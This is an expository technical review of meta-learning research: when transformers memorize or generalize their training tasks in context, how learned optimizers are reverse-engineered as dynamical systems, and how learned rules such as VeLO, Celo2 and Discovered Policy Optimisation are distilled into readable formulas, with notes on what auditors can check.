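A list of the training tasks doesn't settle which prior a network has absorbed. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on problems with eight unknown weights and up to 16 examples. Each problem used one of $M$ weight vectors, which the researchers had drawn from a bell curve before training. A memorizing learner considers only those $M$ vectors and averages them according to how well each fits the examples so far:

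$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the targets. A generalizing learner takes the whole bell curve as its prior. Its estimate is ridge regression, a least-squares fit that penalises large weights:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and targets seen so far.

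Suppose there is only one weight, the training tasks had weights 1 and 3, a new task has weight 2.5, and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. After ten examples with $x = 1$ and $y = 2.5$, the memorizing learner estimates 3.00, because 3 fits the data better than 1. Further examples increase the probability it assigns to 3. Ridge regression estimates $25/10.25 \approx 2.44$ and gets closer to 2.5 with every example.

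For any finite $M$, the memorizing learner has the lowest possible training loss, so a perfectly trained network would memorize. The transformers did so up to about 64 tasks. With more tasks, they did worse than the memorizing learner on the training tasks and much better on new ones. Raventós and colleagues then doubled and quadrupled the amount of training data without adding tasks. The extra data made the networks more like the memorizing learner up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it, even though memorizing would have reduced their training loss. The networks also outperformed a memorizing learner whose stored vectors the researchers had blurred by the best possible amount, so blurred memories of the training vectors don't explain this behavior.

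The researchers call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it differs from Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior. It is close to Bayesian inference with the bell curve as the prior, although the network saw only a finite sample from that curve.

The threshold also depends on the network and the problem. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making that transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, while weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training, lowered it. The threshold also rose roughly in proportion to the number of unknown weights in the problem, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 weights to about 65,000 for 32. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds the same kind of transition when the training tasks are more structured, regardless of the test tasks.

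Aswadi and colleagues also found the shift in the networks' posteriors, which they recovered with predictive Monte Carlo. They trained 17 regression networks on between 1 and 65,536 tasks, and the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing answer towards the generalizing one as the number of tasks grew. The recovered prior was less informative for large numbers of tasks, where the sample of weight vectors looks much like the bell curve it came from. In another family, networks saw balls of 12 colours drawn from urns with unknown proportions. With prompts of 16 balls, the shift appeared in the recovered posteriors but not in the networks' forecasts. This is the best evidence that the method can detect something that comparing forecasts misses, though it comes from one training run for each number of tasks.

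An auditor who tests a network only on its training tasks can't tell whether it has learned to handle others, because a memorizing learner does best on those tasks. A better test, from Raventós and colleagues, uses weight vectors halfway between pairs of training vectors. On these, a network trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memorizing learner, one trained on 1,024 beat it but fell short of ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression. If a network fails, the auditor shouldn't accept more data from the same tasks as a remedy, because when there are fewer tasks than the network needs to generalize, more data makes the problem worse.

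### Transient generalization

A network can also generalize for a while and then stop. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on similar regression problems for 150,000 steps and measured their error on new tasks throughout. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the networks first became more like ridge regression, then shifted towards memorizing the training tasks, and their error on new tasks rose again.

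| Training tasks | Step with lowest error on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge regression |

Networks trained on 362 or more tasks ended near ridge regression. This threshold is far below the one Raventós and colleagues reported, but these networks had fewer, wider layers and were trained differently, so the two aren't directly comparable.

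Carroll and colleagues explain the reversal as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution after $n$ samples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is its loss per sample and $\lambda$ is roughly the number of parameters it effectively uses. Suppose memorizing has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but a $\lambda$ that is 10 higher. After 1,000 samples, its advantage in loss is worth 10 and its extra complexity costs about 69, so ridge regression wins. After 100,000 samples, the advantage is worth 1,000 and the cost is only about 115, so memorizing wins.

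The measured complexity of the memorizing networks did rise with the number of tasks, and it passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the reversal began. But it levelled off above 32 tasks, which the researchers had not expected. The formula also implies that every network should eventually memorize, but those above the threshold showed no sign of it. Carroll and colleagues leave this unresolved, and acknowledge that the formula describes Bayesian inference over weights, not training by gradient descent.

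*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to other tasks, including urns, and explains the choice of strategy by a similar trade-off. In this account, a network's forecasts are a weighted average of a memorizing forecast and a generalizing one, and training gradually changes the weighting.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) emphasises learning speed instead. A network takes about the same time to learn the general method however many tasks there are, but takes longer to memorize more tasks, so beyond a certain number it learns the general method first. A second, higher threshold probably reflects the network's limited capacity to store tasks. This would explain why some networks never memorize, and it fits the finding that enlarging a small transformer raised its threshold. *In-Context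 Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence in a simplified model, where the generalizing phase lasts longer when the tasks are more diverse.

Aswadi and colleagues found the same reversal in the posteriors of networks trained on 32 tasks (for regression and urns) or 8 tasks (for chains of symbols), so it isn't limited to regression or to average predictions.

An auditor who tested the 64-task network at step 9,200, about 6% of the way through training, would have certified an ability that the finished network no longer had. She could not have seen this decline in the training loss, because memorizing lowers it. She has to test the checkpoint that people will use, and test again after any further training.

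### Mechanisms or priors

A prior may not be the best description of what a network learns from meta-training. McCoy and Griffiths used an outer loop to find starting weights from which an LSTM could learn a formal language, a set of strings defined by a rule, from a few examples. Most of their training languages were simple, and they concluded that the network had absorbed a prior favouring simplicity. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that such networks instead acquire reusable mechanisms, such as a counter.

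The researchers first generated 5,000 languages of varying complexity and meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on simple ones and others mostly on complex ones. If the networks had copied the training distribution as their prior, the second group should have generalized worse. Both groups learned new languages about equally well, and much better than networks without meta-training. However, the researchers had capped the complexity of the languages, so the test was milder than it sounds, and the "complex" group mostly saw languages of medium complexity.

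In the second experiment, the researchers meta-trained each network on a single language, assigning its symbols at random in every lifetime. Some of these languages require a memory that can grow without limit. In one, every string is a run of a's followed by equally long runs of b's and c's, so a learner has to count. Networks trained on a single language of this kind did at least as well on other languages as those trained on all 5,000. Training on a language that needs no such memory, such as repeated a's, gave little consistent benefit, and was worse preparation even for learning other languages that don't need it.

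Goodale and colleagues repeated the meta-training with GRUs, recurrent networks similar to LSTMs that earlier research had found unable to learn counters, and the GRUs did not benefit. This fits the mechanism account, but GRUs differ from LSTMs in other ways, and the researchers did not look for counters inside the LSTMs.

These results are good evidence against the claim that a network simply copies the frequencies of its training tasks. The network could still have a prior, since a network with a ready-made counter will favour rules that involve counting, and one could call that preference a prior. The regression transformers above the diversity threshold also had a prior that differed from their training distribution. Unlike the transformers, whose weights stay frozen, the LSTMs keep changing their weights as they learn a new language.

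To separate the accounts, researchers could vary the frequencies while keeping the mechanism the same. For example, strings of nested brackets such as (()) fit two rules. One allows any balanced string, including ()(), and the other requires all the opening brackets to come first. Both rules need a counter. Researchers could meta-train one network mostly on the first rule and another mostly on the second, then train both on the same few ambiguous strings. If the networks had absorbed the frequencies as a prior, their predictions should differ on whether an opening bracket can follow a closing one. If they had acquired only a counter, their predictions should match. Researchers could also locate the counter and disable it, which should impair the learning of every language that requires counting, however common it was in training, and mostly spare the learning of other languages.

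## Reverse-engineering a learned optimizer as a dynamical system

Goodale and colleagues inferred their counter from behaviour alone. Learned optimizers are good candidates for looking at mechanisms directly, because people understand the hand-written rules they replace and so have some idea what to look for. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues looked for the mechanisms inside four small optimizers. They treated each one as a dynamical system, a set of numbers that a fixed rule updates at every step, and studied where the numbers settle and how they move near those points.

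### The optimizer as two equations

Let $x$ be one weight of the network in training and $g$ its gradient. The optimizer keeps a memory $h$, a list of numbers, for that weight. At each step it updates the memory and then the weight, with primes marking the new values:

$$h' = F(h, g), \qquad x' = x + w^\top h'$$

The function $F$ updates the memory, and the readout $w$ turns the memory into a change in $x$. The learned optimizer is a memory-based meta-learner whose observations are gradients and whose actions are weight changes.

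Momentum, a standard hand-written method, has the same form. Its memory is a single number, the velocity, with $h' = \beta h + g$ and $w = -\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the momentum coefficient $\beta$ is the fraction of the old velocity kept at each step.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a small GRU for $F$. Its only input was the gradient. A separate copy ran for every weight, with the same $F$ and $w$ but its own memory. The outer loop adjusted $F$ and $w$ to minimize the average loss over a whole training run. The researchers trained optimizers separately on four kinds of problem:

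- **Linear regression:** random problems of the form $\tfrac12\|Ax-b\|^2$.
- **The Rosenbrock function:** a standard test with two parameters, whose minimum lies in a curved valley. Only the starting point varies.
- **Two moons:** training a network with 8,577 parameters to separate two interlocking crescents of points.
- **MNIST:** training an image network with 82,250 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. Each gradient comes from a batch of 100 images, so it is noisy.

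For comparison, they tuned momentum and two adaptive methods, RMSProp and Adam, on each problem, trying 2,500 random settings per method. The learned optimizer had the lowest average loss over the run on all four problems. This measure favors early progress, and on linear regression momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run. They also list no learning-rate schedule or gradient clipping among the baseline settings they tuned, although practitioners often add both. The results therefore don't show that the learned optimizers would beat a hand-written one with these additions.

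### Plotting the update against the gradient

For a fixed memory $h$, the change in the weight, $\Delta x = w^\top F(h,g)$, depends only on the gradient $g$. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this function of $g$ the update function. Its steepness at $g=0$, the effective learning rate, measures how strongly the weight responds to a small gradient.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, plain gradient descent always gives the line $\Delta x = -0.1g$. Momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ and a current velocity of 5 gives $\Delta x = -0.1(0.9 \times 5 + g) = -0.45 - 0.1g$, which has the same slope but lies 0.45 lower. Other familiar methods also produce recognizable patterns on the plot.

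| Method | Shape of the update function | Effect of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Straight line | None |
| Gradient clipping | Flat beyond a threshold | None |
| Momentum | Straight line | Moves the line up or down |
| RMSProp | Straight line for ordinary gradients | Changes the slope |

An inspector can draw these plots for any optimizer of this form, even if she can't interpret the numbers in its memory. But each plot describes only one memory state, so she also needs to know which states the optimizer reaches.

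### Finding where the memory settles

A fixed point is a memory state that $F$ leaves unchanged while the gradient stays constant. For momentum with $\beta=0.9$ and a gradient of 0, the only fixed point is a velocity of 0. With the gradient held at 1, the only fixed point is a velocity of 10, because $0.9 \times 10 + 1 = 10$.

Nobody can solve for a GRU's fixed points by hand, so the researchers searched for them numerically. They fixed the gradient at some value $g^*$ and adjusted $h$ to minimize

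$$\tfrac12\|F(h,g^*)-h\|^2,$$

half the squared distance that the memory would move in one step. In the momentum example with a gradient of 1, a velocity of 4 becomes 4.6 at the next step, so the quantity is $\tfrac12(0.6)^2 = 0.18$. At a velocity of 10 it is zero. For a GRU, the search returns approximate fixed points, where the memory barely moves, and there may be several of them.

### Why an eigenvalue acts as a momentum coefficient

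Close to a fixed point, a smooth function is almost linear. Suppose the memory has two numbers, with a fixed point at zero, and that nearby

$$h_1' = 0.7h_1 + 0.2h_2 + 0.5g, \qquad h_2' = 0.2h_1 + 0.7h_2 + 0.5g.$$

The sum $s = h_1 + h_2$ acts as a velocity, although neither number does by itself. Adding the equations gives $s' = 0.9s + g$, which is momentum with a coefficient of 0.9. The difference $d = h_1 - h_2$ obeys $d' = 0.5d$, so it halves at each step and the gradient never affects it. The values 0.9 and 0.5 are the eigenvalues of the coefficient matrix.

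The same steps work for a memory of any size. Near a fixed point $h^*$ with a gradient of zero,

$$F(h,g) \approx h^* + J(h-h^*) + b\,g,$$

where the matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, says how each number in the new memory responds to each number in the old one, and $b$ says how each responds to the gradient. A left eigenvector of $J$ is a set of weights $u_j$ for which $u_j^\top J = \beta_j u_j^\top$. If we use these weights to combine the memory's deviations from the fixed point into one number, $v_j = u_j^\top(h-h^*)$, then

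$$v_j' = u_j^\top J(h-h^*) + u_j^\top b\,g = \beta_j v_j + \alpha_j g, \qquad \alpha_j = u_j^\top b.$$

This is the momentum rule, with the eigenvalue $\beta_j$ as its coefficient. Under a constant gradient, the contributions add up to

$$\alpha_j g\,(1+\beta_j+\beta_j^2+\dots) = \frac{\alpha_j g}{1-\beta_j}.$$

With $\beta_j = 0.9$, the velocity reaches about 6.5 times the contribution of a single step after ten steps, and eventually settles at ten times. It settles at twice the contribution with $\beta_j = 0.5$, and at a hundred times with $\beta_j = 0.99$. A velocity with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 never fades. If an eigenvalue is complex, its magnitude determines how quickly the velocity fades.

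A memory of $N$ numbers behaves like $N$ velocities, each with its own coefficient. Most may be irrelevant, because the gradient hardly changes them or the readout doesn't use them.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues had a good test case for this analysis in a linear-regression optimizer that performed exactly as well as tuned momentum. One eigenvalue stood apart from the rest, and its value and corresponding learning rate matched the best settings for momentum, which could also be calculated directly. When they ran only the velocity associated with that eigenvalue, it reproduced the full optimizer's behaviour almost exactly. This is the best evidence in the study because it shows that the mechanism is sufficient on its own. They report no such replacement test for the other mechanisms. With more training, this optimizer began to outperform momentum, so it must have learned something beyond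 momentum.

### The mechanisms they found

The best optimizers for linear regression, Rosenbrock and two moons all used momentum in much the same way. As a run progressed, the memories of all the copies converged to a single fixed point. The memories moved mainly along a line around this point, and shifting a memory along the line moved the update function up or down, as a velocity would. One or two eigenvalues dominated. The MNIST optimizer instead had a line of fixed points, on which different copies came to rest, and it spread its momentum over several velocities with different coefficients.

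The update functions also flattened for large gradients, like gradient clipping. Some flattening is inevitable in this design because the numbers in a GRU's memory are bounded, so a fixed readout can't produce arbitrarily large updates. Flattening is more informative when it begins within the range of gradients that the optimizer actually encounters. On linear regression, nearly all gradients fell on the straight part of the curve, while on Rosenbrock a small but significant share fell on the flat part. The researchers suggest that this lets the optimizer take large steps in the valley without diverging when it lands on the steep slopes outside. On MNIST, very large gradients produced smaller updates than moderately large ones. This happened in several training runs, and the researchers couldn't explain it.

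To look for learning-rate schedules, they fed the optimizer zero gradients from the start of a run. The memory doesn't begin at a fixed point, so it drifts towards one even without input. It drifts in directions that the readout ignores, so the weight doesn't change. But the slope of the update function changes as the memory drifts, which makes the effective learning rate depend on how long the run has lasted. On linear regression and MNIST, this rate first rose and then fell, as in the warm-up and decay schedules that practitioners write by hand. There was no clear schedule on the other two problems. The optimizer's only input is the gradient, so it has no direct information about how long a run will last, and its schedule presumably suits runs of the length used in training.

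The optimizers also adapted their learning rates to the size of the gradients. The researchers studied this by repeating the fixed-point search with the gradient held at many different non-zero values. For momentum with $\beta=0.9$, the fixed points lie on a straight line at $10g$, and the slope of the update function is the same at all of them. On the first three problems, the learned optimizers' fixed points formed an S-shaped curve. Large positive gradients led to one end of the curve and large negative gradients to the other, and the update function was flatter towards both ends. Several large gradients in a row therefore move the memory towards one end of the curve and lower the effective learning rate, which rises again as the gradients shrink.

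RMSProp achieves something similar by dividing each update by a running average of gradient sizes, but the learned optimizers used a new mechanism. The lowest effective learning rates on the curve were close to the best fixed rate for momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that a fixed rate has to be low enough to handle an occasional large gradient, while the learned optimizers can use a higher rate when gradients are small. This may explain part of their advantage. On MNIST, the effective learning rate varied along the line of fixed points found with a gradient of zero.

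The last mechanism appeared only on MNIST. The researchers averaged the memory states of all copies assigned to the same layer and parameter type, either connection weights or biases (constants added to each neuron's input), and found that the averages followed different paths. Effective learning rates were much lower for biases than for weights, and higher in later layers than in earlier ones. At the start of training, biases in the later layers had much larger gradients than weights did, which could explain why the paths differed.

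The researchers warn that these findings are "correlative, not causal", because the optimizer may be responding to something else that varies with depth or type. Each copy receives only its parameter's sequence of gradients, so the groups must differ in those sequences, but the relevant difference could be in the gradients' noise or changes of sign instead of their size. An inspector could test whether size is the cause by replaying the gradients recorded for a connection weight, scaled up to the size typical of a bias. If it is, the copy's effective learning rate should fall to the level of a bias.

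### What the analysis leaves open

For each problem, Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed one small recurrent optimizer, the best they had trained. Most of their evidence is plots in which the optimizer's behaviour resembles that of known methods. They acknowledge that they do not have an overall explanation of how the optimizer's mechanisms work together, and suggest that someone might distil these mechanisms into a compact formula.

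The mechanisms may also not be separate. On Rosenbrock, the line that acts as momentum and the S-shaped curve appear in the same two-dimensional view of the memory, the line when zoomed in and the S when zoomed out. The line may be the middle of the S. If so, an inspector couldn't remove learning-rate adaptation and leave momentum intact.

Understanding the memory is also not enough to predict a training run, because the fixed-point analysis holds the gradient constant. In real training, each update changes the weight and therefore the next gradient. For example, momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ on the loss $\tfrac12cx^2$, whose gradient is $cx$, converges if $\alpha c$ is below 3.8 and diverges if it is above. The memory's eigenvalue is 0.9 in both cases, so it can't be used to predict which will happen. To guarantee convergence, an inspector has to analyse the optimizer and the loss together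 or add a safeguard.

### VeLO, Celo and Celo2

Learned optimizers have since become far more capable and also acquired more hand-written parts. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) defines them to include rules that receive weights, losses and the step number as well as gradients. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) uses all of these. For each tensor (a block of parameters, such as one layer's weights), an LSTM with 512 units generates the weights of a tiny network with two layers of four units. The tiny network then computes the update for each parameter in the tensor. The LSTMs also exchange a shared signal, so how one layer is updated can depend on the others.

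VeLO receives as input much of what the 2020 optimizers had to learn. Hand-written code computes running averages of the gradient with coefficients of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, which provide three ready-made velocities. The LSTM receives the number of dimensions of each tensor, which distinguishes most biases from weights, and the fraction of the run completed, so it doesn't need a drifting memory to track time. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that computing this fraction requires the user to specify the total number of steps in advance.

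VeLO's designers tested it on 83 fairly small tasks. It reduced training loss faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and more than four times faster on about half. It did worse on very large models, on runs near or above 200,000 steps, and on reinforcement learning.

Metz and colleagues studied only VeLO's external behaviour. When they varied the stated length of a run, the loss always dropped sharply just before the end. VeLO's step sizes rose and then fell over a run, and differed by up to a factor of a million between tensors. When they continued training past the stated end without resetting anything, it tended to diverge slowly. They list reverse-engineering VeLO in the manner of the 2020 study as an open question.

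This behaviour reflects the outer loop's objective. The 2020 optimizers, which were trained on average loss, made rapid early progress. VeLO, which was trained only on final loss, may let the loss level off or even rise in the middle of a run. A schedule that happens to serve the objective can produce either result without the optimizer representing the objective internally. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nothing inside their optimizers that looks like a stored goal.

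For a later optimizer, *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) first trained a small network to compute updates, then froze it and trained an LSTM to set one overall step size from the loss and the progress of the run. Training took 24 GPU-hours. They report that Celo outperformed VeLO and 15 hand-written optimizers on a varied set of tasks not seen in training. An inspector can plot the LSTM's step sizes over a whole run as a single curve.

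Celo2, from February 2026, leaves the schedule to the user and has no learned memory. Its network has two layers of eight units. Ordinary code orthogonalizes the update for each matrix, which evens out its strength in different directions, and then rescales the network's output. In the language-model tests, AdamW, a variant of Adam, updated the parameters that represent individual tokens.

| | 2020 optimizers | VeLO | Celo | Celo2 |
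|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned memory | GRU for each parameter | LSTM for each tensor | LSTM for overall step size | None |
| Running averages of gradients | Learned | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written |
| Schedule | Learned on some problems | Learned | Learned separately | Set by the user |
| Receives loss and progress | No | Yes | Yes, for the step size | No |

*Narrowing the Focus* (Kristiansen, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) went furthest in keeping hand-written parts. Its optimizer only sets how to mix the updates from Adam and plain gradient descent in each layer, and how large a step to take. For an image network with 111 separately treated components, it outputs 333 numbers per step. An inspector can tell from these numbers how heavily each component relies on Adam, but not why.

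### Later analyses of learned optimizers

A limited literature search found no fixed-point analysis of VeLO, Celo or Celo2. The closest study was *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023), which examined the updates of the older kind of recurrent optimizers rather than their memories.

Their main test uses the fact that different weights can give the same network. If a neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, doubling the first and halving the second leaves the network's output unchanged for many common types of neuron. The loss is therefore flat along this kind of rescaling, so the gradients must satisfy $2g_{\text{in}} - 3g_{\text{out}} = 0$. The updates from plain gradient descent satisfy the same relation. An optimizer that changed both weights by $-0.01$ would violate it, since $2(-0.01) - 3(-0.01) = 0.01$.

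Sobotka and colleagues found that learned optimizers broke such relations far more than Adam did, and that large violations nearly always accompanied the rapid fall in loss at the start of a run. When they penalized violations in the outer loop, the resulting optimizers performed much worse. This suggests that being able to break the relations is useful, but the penalty produced different optimizers, so the experiment doesn't show how breaking them helps an existing one.

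Repeating the 2020 analysis on VeLO would be difficult. Each LSTM's memory belongs to a whole tensor rather than a single parameter, and the LSTMs share a signal, so an inspector would have to search for fixed points of all their memories together. The inspector would also have to hold many inputs constant, including the fraction of the run completed, which changes throughout a real run.

With Celo2 the search would be easy but almost pointless, because its only memory is a set of running averages whose coefficients the designers chose. The unknown part is the small network that combines them. An inspector couldn't simply plot the network's update against one parameter's gradient, because the code rescales inputs and outputs across a whole matrix and orthogonalization mixes the matrix's entries. She could start with Celo2-base, which omits orthogonalization and AdamW.

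Moudgil and colleagues measured how much each ingredient of Celo2 contributes to performance, but did not analyse what its network computes. They also compared Muon, a hand-written optimizer that orthogonalizes momentum, with a version of Celo2 that differs only in orthogonalizing the learned network's output instead. When each trained a language model of 124 million parameters, Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the final losses were nearly equal, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. The network may compute something close to momentum, or orthogonalization may erase most of the difference between the network's output and momentum. An inspector could find out by recording both at the same steps and comparing their directions before orthogonalization.

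## Replacing a learned rule with a readable formula

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found several mechanisms in their optimizers and suggested that researchers might distil them into a compact formula. Distillation means fitting a simpler model to the inputs and outputs of a learned one, and it is called symbolic distillation when the simpler model is a formula. If the formula works as well as the network, people can run it instead, and anything they prove about the formula then holds for the rule they are using.

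### The procedure

For a learned optimizer, an inspector would proceed as follows:

1. Run the optimizer on real training problems. At every step, record what it receives, such as the last 20 gradients of a weight, and the change it makes to that weight.
2. Search for a short formula that predicts the changes from the inputs.
3. Measure the fit on records left out of the search. The usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that the formula accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit.
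4. Use the formula instead of the network for whole training runs, and compare the final results.

The last step is necessary because a formula can match the learned rule's individual updates almost perfectly and still make training diverge. Suppose the learned rule is plain gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac12cx^2$, with a step size that multiplies the weight $x$ by $1-1.99=-0.99$ each time. The weight overshoots zero at every step but gets 1% closer to it. A formula whose updates are 1% too large has an $R^2$ of 0.9999, but it multiplies $x$ by $1-2.0099=-1.0099$. After 1,000 steps from $x=1$, the weight is about 0.00004 under the learned rule and about 19,000 under the formula.

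With a much smaller step size, the same 1% error would hardly matter, because each new gradient would correct for earlier mistakes. The inspector can't tell from the fit alone whether the error will matter. Errors also change later gradients, so the formula may receive inputs that never appeared in her records.

### Formulas for learned optimizers

In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure to several optimizers built from LSTMs. Their search started with 200 candidate formulas, made random changes to them, such as swapping an operator or deleting a term, and kept those that best fitted 5,000 recorded samples. The formulas were built from arithmetic, powers, exponentials and several functions that flatten or steepen for large inputs. The search took five hours on an ordinary processor.

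For an optimizer that receives only raw gradients, one search produced

$$\Delta x_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\mathrm{asinh}(t)}\Big[\mathrm{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t)+\sum_{i=0}^{19}c_i\tanh(g_{t-i})\Big)-1\Big],$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and the $c_i$ are fitted constants. The exponential makes the steps shrink over time, and the sum over past gradients resembles momentum. The function erfc always lies between 0 and 2, so the bracket lies between −1 and 1 and no update can exceed 0.013. These are the mechanisms that linearization had found in other optimizers, but here an inspector can prove the limit on the update in one line.

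The proof applies to the formula, so it is little evidence about the LSTM unless the formula fits the LSTM well. Zheng and colleagues first tested the search on known optimizers. It recovered gradient descent exactly. Momentum with a coefficient of 0.6 weights the latest gradients by 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13, and the search found 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12. The fit for Adam had an $R^2$ of 0.89 in this test, but only 0.25 and 0.31 on two other problems. On those two problems, the $R^2$ was 0.46 and 0.54 for the learned optimizer with raw gradients, compared with 0.93 or 0.94 for optimizers that also receive Adam-style averages.

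The researchers call the fits reliable, which is fair only for the last group. With an $R^2$ of about 0.5, quite different formulas can fit equally well. For one optimizer, the search found a formula that uses values from up to four steps back ($R^2$ of 0.54). When the researchers removed the hyperbolic functions from the building blocks, the search found one that uses values from up to seven steps back ($R^2$ of 0.53). An inspector couldn't tell from these formulas how many past steps the optimizer uses.

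To compare optimizers, Zheng and colleagues score each formula's complexity by its number of operators, their variety and the number of inputs. An optimizer's "mapping complexity" is the score of the simplest formula that approximates it within a set error. The raw-gradient optimizer scored 183, and the one that performed best scored 67. The best performer's formula is a weighted sum of recent inputs, each passed through a tanh, but those inputs already contain running averages divided by the typical size of the gradient. The researchers acknowledge that much of the complexity has moved into the hand-written code that prepares the inputs.

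A more complex formula isn't necessarily a better replacement. An image network trained with formulas distilled from the best optimizer reached 93.5% accuracy with a formula of complexity 10 and 95.4% with one of complexity 100. With a formula of complexity 200, it reached 12.0%, barely better than guessing among the ten classes. That formula had probably fitted noise in the recorded samples.

### How well the formulas transfer

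The image network was a ResNet-50 with 23.5 million parameters, far too large for the researchers to train the original LSTM optimizers on. Instead, they distilled formulas from optimizers trained on small problems, one with only ten variables, and then tuned the coefficients on the large network. Formulas from the best optimizer reached 91.3% to 94.4% before tuning and about 95.4% afterwards, regardless of which of three small problems the optimizer had trained on. Formulas from the raw-gradient optimizer ranged from 13.4% to 83.2% before tuning, and tuning hardly helped. How well a formula fits its optimizer therefore seems to matter for transfer, though the two optimizers also differ in their inputs.

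The best hand-tuned baseline reached 95.31%, so the advantage over it was too small to mean much. With its coefficients fixed, the formula also did better than AdamW in six language tasks, but both used the same learning rate, which may not have suited AdamW. Tuning also turns the formula into a new optimizer that keeps the general form of the old one but no longer describes the LSTM, so an inspector who wants to understand the LSTM has to study the untuned version.

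### Discovered Policy Optimisation

In the most successful case, from reinforcement learning, people found the formula by looking at plots. A policy gives each action a probability. Let $r$ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let $A$ be its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average. Increasing $rA$ makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, but estimates of $A$ are noisy, so large changes are risky. PPO, a widely used algorithm, therefore removes the incentive to push $r$ further once it has moved a set distance from 1, such as 20%.

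We can write this brake as a penalty $f(r,A)$, called a drift function, which the algorithm subtracts from $rA$. *Mirror Learning* (2022) proves that if $f$ is never negative, and both $f$ and its slope are zero at $r=1$, then no update makes the policy worse and the policy converges to an optimal one. The proof assumes exact advantages and a full maximization at every update, which real training only approximates.

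In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to serve as $f$, with these conditions built into its structure. The outer loop optimised the network for the final performance of agents trained with it to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The network started close to PPO's penalty. The researchers built all its inputs from $r$ and $A$, partly to keep it analysable. A single heat map could therefore show the push on $r$ for every pair of values.

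They saw two consistent differences from PPO. If an action with a negative advantage had already become much less likely, the learned rule pushed its probability back up, so the agent kept trying it occasionally. For actions with a positive advantage, the push faded gradually, and it faded fastest for the most extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors. The researchers put both features into a formula:

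$$f(r,A)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((r-1)A-2\tanh((r-1)A/2)\big) & A\ge 0\\[2pt] \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A\ln r-0.6\tanh(A\ln r/0.6)\big) & A<0\end{cases}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The push on $r$ is the slope of $rA-f$, so we can calculate it directly. The table assumes that PPO's limit is 20%.

| Advantage $A$ | Ratio $r$ | Push under PPO | Push under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
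| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | +0.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | +0.54 |

At $r=0.5$, the formula reverses the push on a bad action. In the last two rows, both actions have doubled in probability, but the action that looks three times as good gets the weaker push.

The formula performed as well as the network in ten runs per environment. Both outperformed PPO in most of the simulated-robot tasks, although Lu and colleagues had used only Ant in the outer loop and had not retuned any settings. They caution that the learned rule may be fitted to details of the PPO code they built on.

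The formula omits sharp spikes that appeared in the heat map near $r=1$. Adding them to the formula didn't improve performance, so the researchers suspect that the spikes are artifacts of how they built the network. This is a good reason to leave the spikes out of a replacement, but someone who needs to predict the original network's updates would still have to include them.

### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, a later discovered rule from Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *disco rl*, *Nature*, 2025), is much harder to put into a formula. It builds on the idea in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* of letting the outer loop discover both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Each agent outputs some predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance. A shared meta-network turns each agent's predictions and rewards into the loss that trains that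 agent. The outer loop adjusts the meta-network to improve a large population of agents, each in its own environment.

After meta-training on 57 Atari games, the rule trained agents successfully on other collections of games. Adding more varied environments to the meta-training made the rule stronger. Oh and colleagues found that the discovered predictions pick out important events in the near future, such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's policy is.

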